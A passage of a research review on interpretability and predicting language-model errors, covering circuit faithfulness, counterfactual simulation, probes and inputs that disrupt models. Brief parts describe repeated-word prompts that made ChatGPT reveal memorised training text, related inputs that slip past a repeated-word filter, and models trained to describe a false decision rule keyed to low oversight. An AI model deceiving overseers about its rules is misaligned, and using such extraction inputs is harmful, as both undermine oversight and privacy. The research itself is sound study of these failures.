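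*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier connected the object with gaps in this circuit. It looked for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from their models. In one comparison, the model was right and the circuit wrong on all ten of the worst prompts for the name task. One prompt described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model gave "Stephen" and the circuit gave "Jacob". Seven of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, although the prompts used eight different objects. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. In their cases the omitted parts helped the model find the right name, while in those of Zhang and colleagues they led it to the wrong one.

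### What follows for explaining errors

The 26-head circuit describes fairly well how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name. But on most of the prompts where the model fails, the circuit gives the right answer, so it cannot explain those errors. Knowing how a model succeeds at a task is therefore not enough to know why it fails. Yet researchers often look for mechanisms using only prompts the model gets right, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they selected their arithmetic neurons. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the name task and found that the same name mover in GPT-2 small receives different signals depending on which name comes first. However, it too covered only prompts that the model answered correctly.

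The repair also suggests that many of the missing errors have specific causes that researchers can find, and that heads that normally produce the right name can produce the wrong one when their inputs change slightly. This fits the idea that errors are side effects of shared mechanisms. It is not evidence that saving capacity is the reason, because nobody has shown why a word like "bone" affects the choice of a name. Overlapping features could have this effect, but Zhang and colleagues did not test for that or identify which property of the object matters.

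The enlarged circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors. The counts for the two routes come from running reduced circuits, where heads receive partly artificial inputs. The case study covers only one small model and one kind of failure, because Zhang and colleagues counted an error only when the model preferred the repeated name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks for signs of failure inside the same model, reports that the model is about 80 percent accurate on this task. That is far below 99 percent, presumably because the paper also counts a prompt as a failure when the model's first choice is neither name.

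Zhang and colleagues regard error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. If a circuit fails to reproduce an error, either it omits something that influenced the model's choice or the ablation has disturbed the parts it kept. Even a circuit that reproduces the error might do so by a different computation from the model's.

### How much the score depends on the method

The name circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported in 2024 that cutting individual connections instead of replacing whole heads gave scores substantially above the original 87 percent, and that some combinations of reasonable choices gave scores above 100 percent or below 0. The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose the correct name leads by 4 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full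 model, and by 3 and 0.3 in the circuit. Averaging the leads before dividing gives a recovery of 80 percent, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 188 percent. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and the circuit was unfaithful on many of them despite being faithful on average.

This sensitivity arises partly because the replacement helps define the task. Average values over similar sentences still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit also has to determine that the answer is a name. Neither choice is wrong, but the two tests require different circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, therefore reports results for several replacements side by side.

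Replacement values can even supply the circuit's answer. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso filled in values from unrelated prompts, the values in seven of the ten worst docstring cases came from the same prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit predicted "file" each time, although the word did not appear in the function it was meant to describe.

A circuit's score also depends on the version of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on prompts with two names scored 0.94 on such prompts but 0.62 when letters replaced the names.

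These problems can lead researchers to choose the worse of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size that the same automatic method had found for the same task. They judged a circuit better if it matched more of the model's answers on new prompts, including its wrong answers in all but one task. Across four methods and four tasks, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 13 to 24 percent of pairs. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of 1 to 2 points of agreement. Losses could be much larger when faithfulness was measured with zeros. Among variants of a circuit for comparing years, this measure favoured the worse one in 53 percent of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points.

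Geng and colleagues attribute these reversals to running a circuit outside the intact model. They took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and gave both circuits some of the values the intact model would have supplied. They tried up to 50 random sets of these values for each pair, and in 96 cases they found a set that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. Some sets restored most of the missing inputs, but in 60 cases about 5 percent of them was enough.

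Error agreement also depends on the replacement used. For the 26-head name circuit, it was 15 percent with averages, 41 percent with values from other prompts and 10 percent with trained constants. A low figure alone therefore doesn't show how much of the error's cause lies outside the circuit. Restoring the 63 heads provides better evidence, because it improved error agreement under both replacements Zhang and colleagues tried.

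## Predicting which answers will be wrong

A circuit that reproduces a model's known errors may not help predict new ones. Users need a warning before they rely on an answer, especially when the question differs from those in earlier tests. Two studies from 2025 looked for such warnings inside models. One scored individual answers by checking for the internal signals that normally produce right answers. The other examined hundreds of small models and predicted which rule each would follow on unfamiliar inputs, using internal signs that did not always cause the behaviour.

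### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the signal that normally determines a right answer is present when the model answers a new question. Its inventors tried it on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task asks whether a price falls within a range, as in "Does the following item cost between $4.00 and $9.00? Item: $6.50." Interpretability researchers had already proposed that models check the price against each bound separately and answer "Yes" if it passes both checks.

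1. Using questions that the model answered correctly, the researchers search for the directions in the residual stream that carry each check. In Llama, the lower-bound check was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.
2. They run the model on a new question, for example one with prices in pounds. Suppose it answers "Yes", which implies that the price passed both checks.
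3. They copy the lower-bound signal from this run into a question with a known answer, in which the item is too cheap but below the upper bound. The model normally answers "No" to that question.
4. If the copied signal means "passed", the answer should change to "Yes". If it stays "No", the model probably reached its answer to the new question in some other way, and that answer deserves less trust.
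5. They repeat this with other known questions and with the other check. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer.

The copying is a form of patching restricted to a few directions. If $h_s$ is the state in the new question, $h_b$ the state in the known one, and the columns of $R$ are the directions, then the known question continues from

$$h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

This replaces only the part of $h_b$ along the directions. The search adjusts $R$ until copying produces the answer that the copied check implies.

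Value probing trains a simple classifier to predict the result of the check from the model's state along the same directions, again using only questions that the model answered correctly. For a new question, the score is the classifier's confidence, which is low when the state falls between "passed" and "failed" or far from both. This method copies nothing and avoids the many extra runs that counterfactual simulation needs.

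The researchers compared these methods with two alternatives. Output confidence is the probability the model gave its answer. A correctness probe is a classifier trained to separate right from wrong answers using the model's internal state, whether or not the part it reads affects the answer. They judged each method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

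### Results on familiar and altered questions

The researchers fitted all the methods on ordinary questions, then altered the questions in ways that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same. The table shows five of the ten alterations. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary questions, then for altered ones. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, the table uses whichever version of the method scored best. The probe reads the last token of the prompt.

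| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy | Output confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price range, with pounds instead of dollars | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Name task, with names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| A city's country, with the prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
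| Exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Refusing to identify Harry Potter passages, with longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first on 8 of the 10 altered sets and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over the rival methods. Its advantage was largest where the alteration lowered the model's accuracy most. In one series of tests, the researchers showed the model two examples from one country, then asked it to name the country of a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. Examples from Suriname lowered accuracy most, and with them confidence scored only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

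Confidence was competitive on familiar questions with short, fixed answers, such as the name task and the MMLU exam questions. On the MMLU questions, the causal methods gained little even after the alterations. These questions cover 57 subjects and share only the multiple-choice format, so the researchers could locate the signal for the position of the chosen option but not the reasoning behind the choice. That signal can be clear even when the model has chosen the wrong option.

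The location of the signal accounts for part of the advantage. An ordinary correctness probe trained where the causal signal occurs scored 0.92 in the Suriname test, almost as high as counterfactual simulation, but only 0.81 on Chinese names and 0.69 on prices in pounds. Some signals in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of its correctness, probably because the model computes them easily whether the answer is right or wrong.

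### Later tests of internal warnings

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found smaller and less consistent gains when they adapted both causal methods to computer code in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs that the models had written were correct, and tried to predict which of these yes-or-no verdicts were right. When they fitted the methods on one programming language and tested them on another, a probe on the causal directions in Qwen3-Coder beat output confidence by 0.09 and the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average. The advantage was inconsistent for gpt-oss, and it did not hold when the tasks changed from algorithm puzzles to practical programs that call software libraries.

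Campos and colleagues found that the gain came from the learned directions, not from copying values between runs. This favours value probing, which needs less compute, since their version of counterfactual simulation took 16 extra runs per program. They also tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct. Those predictions carried over better between sets of tasks, but largely because the methods detected difficult problems. The methods were much worse at identifying which of several programs for the same problem would work.

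A related method measures how hard it is to change a model's answer by altering its internal state. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found the word that a model seemed about to produce and pushed the state towards or away from that word, with increasing strength, until the answer changed. On trivia questions, changing Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers took an average push of 8.6 percent of the state's length, compared with 3.3 percent for its wrong answers. The method needs no labelled answers, but it predicted errors only modestly well, with AUC-ROC values between 0.56 and 0.75 across five datasets and three models. The size of the required push also correlated with ordinary measures of uncertainty in the output, though the strength of the correlation varied a great deal.

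In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested an internal method that beat output measures on arithmetic by more than the 0.09 that Campos and colleagues found on code. They replaced the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with substitutes made of more interpretable features, and for each step of the model's reasoning they drew a graph of which features influenced which. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features. On multi-step arithmetic, the classifier reached an AUC-ROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative, a measure calculated from the logits.

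This classifier did not transfer well.

| Training data for the classifier | AUC-ROC on arithmetic | AUC-ROC on school maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| School maths problems | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Logical expressions | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| None (best output measure) | 0.76 | 0.63 |

A classifier trained on a different kind of task did worse than a simple output measure that needs no training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different traces in the graph. When the task is familiar, the comparison favours their method because it learned from labelled steps, while the output measures were fixed formulas. The graph's properties also included the final probability and its entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), so the classifier had some of the same information as the output measures.

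The graphs also helped repair errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model first computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrongly multiplied 7 by 14. The classifier flagged this step and identified an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer. An output measure could have flagged the step but not identified a feature to change. However, Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for routine checking.

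### Which rule will a model follow?

In the second 2025 study, which they later revised and extended, researchers predicted a model's general behaviour instead of scoring single answers. They trained 270 small transformers, with one, two or three layers, to classify strings of parentheses as "true" or "false". In the training data, every "true" string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like "(())". Every "false" string had unequal numbers. A model could therefore classify the training strings perfectly either by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order and did not appear in training.

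All the models scored at least 99 percent on familiar strings but differed widely on the new ones. Sixty-six always followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time. Many of the others were in between.

To predict these differences, the researchers examined only the models' attention on familiar strings. At the end of a string, some heads consistently distinguished positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from positions where they had not. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. However, only 68 percent of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

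The researchers then tested whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour. They forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier token and measured how often each model still followed the nesting rule.

- Some heads favour the positions that break the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less often after the change, so the patterns had supported it.
- Other heads favour the positions that break the rule only when the final position does too. Models with these heads followed the rule more often after the change, so the patterns had worked against it, even though their presence went along with it just as strongly.

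This reversal appears only when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on the new strings. A forecast can use only their behaviour on familiar strings, and when the researchers sorted the heads that way, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. About a quarter of the heads classed as the second kind on familiar strings behaved like the first kind on new ones. The parentheses models are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem that a useful advance sign can oppose the behaviour it predicts.

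A second set of 79 models provides a clearer example of a feature that predicts behavior without apparently causing it. These six-layer models learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause. In 59 models, an attention head in the first three layers attended to the main auxiliary on most familiar sentences. The presence of such a head predicted whether a model would follow the grammatical rule, moving the main auxiliary, on new sentences with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. However, disabling these heads changed how often the models followed that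 rule by less than one percentage point on average.

### An old heuristic that came back

Some one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They answered "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise. They could not have relied on this heuristic alone for familiar strings, where it would have made many mistakes. But most one-layer models seem to have used it on the new strings for part of training. In 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights the model does not need), the heuristic remained at the end of training. It determined their answers on the new strings, although other computations outweighed it on familiar ones.

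A description of the model's normal method would leave out this failure, much as the circuit for choosing between two names leaves out the influence of "bone". The failure also suggests a cause other than saving capacity. The model no longer needed the heuristic, and a penalty that encourages economical use of weights removed it.

Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often had substantial effects on new strings. Across models, the two effects correlated at just 0.24. The researchers suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

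### Must a predictive sign be a cause?

The two papers disagree about what makes an internal sign trustworthy. The counterfactual simulation paper argues that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behaviour. The parentheses paper argues that prediction is worthwhile in itself, and that a sign can help predict behaviour without passing a causal test.

An internal pattern can predict a model's answers without causing them. Training conditions that lead a model to learn a grammatical rule may also produce a particular attention pattern, so the pattern indicates the rule even if the model no longer depends on the pattern. It is harder to know when such a connection will persist. The parentheses researchers learned of the connection from many models trained on the same task. A company with one large model has no comparable set of models in which to check whether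 a pattern and a rule occur together.

The connection was also weaker for unfamiliar kinds of model. The attention heads predicted the rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.85 when the researchers held out models at random, but only 0.73 when they held out every model with a particular number of layers and amount of weight decay. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proposes using circuits extracted from the original data to rank models by how well they will generalise, which would apply the causal approach to this kind of forecast.

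A causal signal gives a better reason to expect success on new inputs, but it doesn't guarantee it. Counterfactual simulation assumes that a signal found on familiar questions plays the same role in altered ones. This is plausible when dollars become pounds, because the task still requires the same two checks. In the new parentheses strings, however, two rules that had always agreed give different answers, and the effect of an ablation on familiar inputs was a poor guide to its effect on these strings. The better results for causal signals therefore apply mainly to new versions of a known task.

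### What an outside tester could have done

These results do not establish that internal methods beat behavioural testing, because the comparison was with output confidence, which gives one number per answer and doesn't test how the model behaves on the new kind of question. In the main comparison, no method received any labelled examples of the altered questions. The researchers used ordinary questions to choose settings such as the temperature applied to the confidence scores, and the best temperature for those questions was often not the best for the altered ones.

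A small labelled sample might have helped the rivals a lot. If a tester checks 100 questions with Chinese names, about 17 answers will be wrong, compared with 2 in 100 ordinary questions. That would reveal the problem immediately and provide a few errors to learn a pattern from. For prices in pounds, a sample of the same size would contain about 9 errors instead of 4, a difference too small to be sure of.

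*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that correctness probes fail on new kinds of input because the relationship between the model's state and correctness changes. The state still contains information about correctness, and probes trained and tested on the same kind of input can do well. This suggests that labelled examples of the altered questions could close some of the gap between ordinary probes and causal methods, but the comparison did not test this.

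In the parentheses study, the number of layers, the width and the weight decay predicted a model's rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.95, without any information from the model's internals. This was higher than the AUC-ROC from attention patterns. Attention patterns predicted better only for combinations of settings absent from the training examples, where the AUC-ROC from the three settings fell to 0.54. A tester who thought of trying "())(" could have observed the rule directly instead of predicting it.

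Outside testers can also obtain much more than a single confidence score. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, 2025) asked a model about 50 further questions after each answer, such as whether it thought the answer was correct. They then trained a simple classifier on the probabilities the model assigned to "yes". For Llama3-70B, they trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on another.

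| Method | From questions about a supplied passage to open questions | In the other direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the internal state | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| One question about confidence after the answer | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| About 50 follow-up questions | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The figures are AUC-ROC values. The probe did no better than chance on the new questions, while the outside methods still worked. The extra questions added a lot in one direction but almost nothing in the other. Sam and colleagues did not compare their method with causal signals, so counterfactual simulation might have beaten the probe here as well.

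A different model can also learn to predict the errors. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on records of which answers from eight models had been right. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama-3.1-8B's exam answers with an AUC-ROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for Llama's own judgement. When the questions changed to trivia, Qwen ranked answers by likely correctness better than a predictor trained on trivia. Its probabilities were as accurate as that predictor's after an adjustment using about 700 labelled answers, or 5 percent of the trivia dataset.

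Xiao and colleagues also found that models have little special knowledge of whether they will answer correctly. After similar training, Llama3-70B predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly with 77.6 percent accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2 percent accuracy. These results concern what a model can learn to report about itself, so they do not rule out internal signals that researchers can measure but the model cannot report.

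*Pinocchio* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a small external model, which scored 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the confidence that models stated in words. The external model also ranked right answers above wrong ones when several models had answered the same question differently, so its predictions did not depend only on the question's difficulty.

Internal signals seem most useful when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes, which read a model's internal state, with measures based on its output. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 and the output measures 0.44 to 0.64. On three ordinary benchmarks, asking Qwen2-7B whether its answer was true worked about as well as reading its internal state. A model that has learned a misconception will express it with confidence,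 so its output gives little warning of the error. A more accurate external model might detect the error, but the output measures in the comparison used only the model's own outputs.

### A comparison with equal examples

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran the fairest test of what internal access adds. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, a rule might be to answer "yes" only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

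For each model, an outside tester saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and predicted its decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from the ten examples, and GPT-4.1 applied it. Other testers used the same two models and examples, but each also received the results of one interpretability method. The researchers varied whether the models being tested had learned to explain their real rule, give no explanation or confidently describe a false rule.

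When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each field affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that gradients mostly reflected which fields mattered for the decision, while the other methods mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input.

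The methods ranked in much the same order with anywhere from 3 to 50 examples, so the result does not depend on giving the tester exactly ten. But the rules were artificial and the models were small. The testers also had to recover a rule that the models followed almost perfectly, and such a rule is easier to define than an unexpected error. No published study appears to have compared how well behavioural testers and counterfactual simulation predict the remaining errors when both use the same small labelled sample of altered questions.

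## Finding failures that no test has covered

Scoring a model's answers reveals errors only on the inputs tested. Developers can test only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive, so they need to decide which to try. Two studies from 2025 used explanations of a model's internals to find new inputs that disturb it. Behavioural methods can also anticipate failures, and they have predicted more of them across more models.

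### A string that disrupts line counting

Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit, although its input does not include a count of the characters in each line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines are at most about 50 characters wide. The last line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting its space and full stop. The model assigns a probability of 0.79 to a line break.

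1. Several heads in the first layer look back to the last line break. Each attends to the break for a certain number of tokens, then shifts its attention to more recent tokens. Together, these shifts indicate how many tokens the line contains. The heads convert this into characters by assuming about four per token and correcting for unusually long or short ones. Heads in the second layer sharpen the estimate.
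2. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines and respond when the current line is nearly full.
3. Near the end of the model, features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and favour a line break if the word is too long.

When the researchers replaced the internal count with the average for another position in the line, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

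Gurnee and colleagues then examined what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to source code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to the string "@@" instead. This string marks the start of a section in a diff, where it may make sense to restart the count. They then inserted "@@" into the prose example without changing the length of the line. The insertion drew some of the heads' attention to "@@" and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, although a break was still correct.

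As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. Seven had a much larger effect, and most of these were code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to affect the prediction more.

The researchers predicted the effect of "@@" and which heads were involved, but they found the other six strings by trying many. Trying the 180 strings in random order would turn up one of the seven after about 23 attempts on average, so studying the heads saved few prompts. Studying them was more useful for suggesting the experiment, since a tester looking only at ordinary line breaking would have no reason to put code symbols into prose.

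The account also fits how the model compared line lengths. When asked which of two lines was shorter, the model could be misled by "@@" in one of them. But if the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line, as we would expect if it measured from "@@" onwards. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model misapplies something it learned from diffs. That would mean it treats two situations alike, but they did not test whether doing so saves capacity.

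T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the counting mechanism in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Correct line breaks | How well a linear readout recovers the character count (1 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 family | 12–20% | 0.36 (smallest model) |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

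The corresponding readout for Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.985 on other texts. Its count was clear after the first layers, while in the open models it was clearest later, between layers 3 and 18. The open models therefore also represent their position in the line. GPT-2 XL is larger than Pythia-410m but placed only 20 percent of line breaks correctly. T-Tech attributes this to differences in training data. T-Tech did not test whether the same kinds of heads do the counting or whether "@@" disrupts it, so there is no evidence yet that the illusion occurs in other models.

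### Why models fail to keep repeating a word

When a user asks a language model to repeat a single word many times, the model may stop repeating it and write unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaMA-1 wrote "poem" several times and then began an essay about the United States in the 19th century. Earlier research found that ChatGPT could reveal memorised training text after such a request.

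Yona and colleagues traced the failure to the special role of the first token. Many heads, including those in LLaMA-2, give this token a large share of their attention, apparently because attention not needed elsewhere does no harm there.

1. Heads in the first layer prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and this leaves a distinctive mark in its vector.
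2. In the next layer, a few neurons respond to the mark by making the vector very large.
3. Heads in later layers attend strongly to the large vector.

A long run of one word leaves the same mark. A head's output is a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to, and an average over identical tokens is the same as for one of them. Suppose $k$ other tokens come before the run, and each has an attention score $s$ higher than each copy of the word. After $n$ copies, those earlier tokens receive this share of the attention:

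$$\frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s}+n}$$

If five earlier tokens each have an attention score 4 higher than that of a repeated word, they receive 96 percent of the attention after 10 copies of the word, 21 percent after 1,000 and 6 percent after 4,000. The output therefore approaches the output for that word alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues proved that the same convergence holds for a whole transformer with the usual ways of encoding positions. In practice, the effect took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

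Silencing the neurons shrank the vectors of both the first token and the repeated words. The researchers also edited the model to stop later positions from activating one of these neurons. In the examples they show, the edited model kept repeating the word. Its scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points.

In this account, the failure depends on what the first layer can distinguish, and exact repetition is only one way to make it fail. Yona and colleagues therefore predicted that some inputs with no repeated word would have the same effect, and they found inputs that produced the same abnormally large vectors in LLaMA-2. A filter that blocks repeated words would miss these inputs. An outside tester who knew about the original failure would probably have varied the word or the number of repetitions, whereas the researchers used the mechanism to find inputs that do not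 resemble the known failure.

The evidence for this prediction comes mostly from the model's internal activity, and the researchers did not measure how often the new inputs lead to wrong or unsafe output. Some words, such as "dust", do not produce large vectors in LLaMA-2 even when repeated. The first layer's behaviour was also unique to LLaMA-2 among the models they examined, so someone testing another model would have to repeat much of the analysis.

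### Errors that follow a planted shortcut

To predict errors from a mechanism, researchers must first find the mechanism and then work out which errors it will cause. They can study the second step alone by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as "add(square(double(2)), 1)", which equals 7 when only the last digit of each result is kept. The models wrote out every step of the calculation. In the training examples, some feature of these written steps always agreed with the final answer, so a model could rely on it instead of calculating. The researchers then tested the models on new expressions in the same format, where the feature and the answer disagreed. The table shows four of the six shortcuts they tried.

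| Planted shortcut | Accuracy while the shortcut held | Accuracy after it stopped holding | Answers that followed the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result of a deeply nested step | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| A total of values weighted by position | 100% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer comes at an odd or even position | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

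If the models had guessed among ten digits, only about a tenth of their answers would have matched the shortcut. The last two figures in the bottom row add up to 100 percent, presumably because there were only two possible answers, so every error counted as following the shortcut. But a model that guessed between two answers would have been right half the time.

Anyone who knew the shortcut could therefore have predicted most of these wrong answers exactly. But Yang and colleagues knew it because they had planted it, and they judged the models only by their outputs, so the experiment does not show that analyzing the weights would have revealed it. A tester who noticed the coincidence in the training data could have made the same predictions.

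The failures did not come from a lack of capacity. Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer that reads all the written steps can also follow the correct method, with only a modest increase in size. They also trained models of the same design that saw only the current step and so could not use the shortcut. These models scored 86 to 99.7 percent on the same tests. The researchers attribute the shortcuts to learning's tendency to favour the simpler rule, the one with the shorter description, when two rules fit all the training examples. This resembles the compression claim, except that the model has room for the correct rule and still learns a simpler one.

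Their theory also offers a way to look for failures. Suppose a model has learned a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current step. They proved that the model must then get at least one step right within a training example but wrong when that step appears alone. A tester can look for such errors by splitting problems the model solves into steps and presenting each step separately. The theorem does not establish how many steps will fail, and nobody knows how to measure the length of the rules a large language model has learned.

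### Predictions from the training objective

A researcher can also make predictions from what a model was trained to do, without examining the model. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) starts from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word of internet text. It predicts that a model will do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. It also predicts that the probability of the input will have a smaller effect than that of the answer.

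One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct word over another by 20 to 1, but the other word is 50 times as likely to appear in that sentence. If the model combines these odds, it favours the wrong word by 2.5 to 1. A perfect decoder would not make this error, since the cipher leaves no doubt about the answer. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one.

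In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model with additional training in reasoning. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. The five earlier models they compared showed the same trend, and all six models showed it on three other tasks.

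Earlier work by McCoy and colleagues had also predicted that models would do worse on rare versions of a task, but this effect was much weaker in o1. The model formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for the usual first letter. The difference was clearer on harder tasks, such as sorting a list of words that all began with "i", where o1 was more accurate in alphabetical order than in reverse. The prediction was right about the direction of the effect, but not always about whether it would cause errors.

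*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested later models, including reasoning models, with automatically generated instructions for the cipher. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue from "z" to "a". These results come from models well behind the strongest of late 2026, so they do not show how large the effect is today.

We can argue from the training objective that models will have preferences, but not which ones a particular model has. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured these preferences from output probabilities. They asked Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models which shift had produced various strings of random letters. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, so averaging each model's answers over many strings in effect isolated its preferences. Every model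 clearly favoured some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. A tester could use such a pattern to guess which wrong shift a model will fall back on, but random strings can't confirm the guess because they have no right answer.

### Forecasting from samples of outputs

These predictions concern kinds of input on which a model is weak, but developers also want to know how often a particular failure will occur in use. The direct method is to sample answers and count failures, but rare failures require many more samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples, which would contain about ten examples of it.

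The forecasts of Jones and colleagues avoid much of this cost by extrapolating from each test query's chance of producing a harmful answer. Let $Q(n)$ be the chance that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-b}$$

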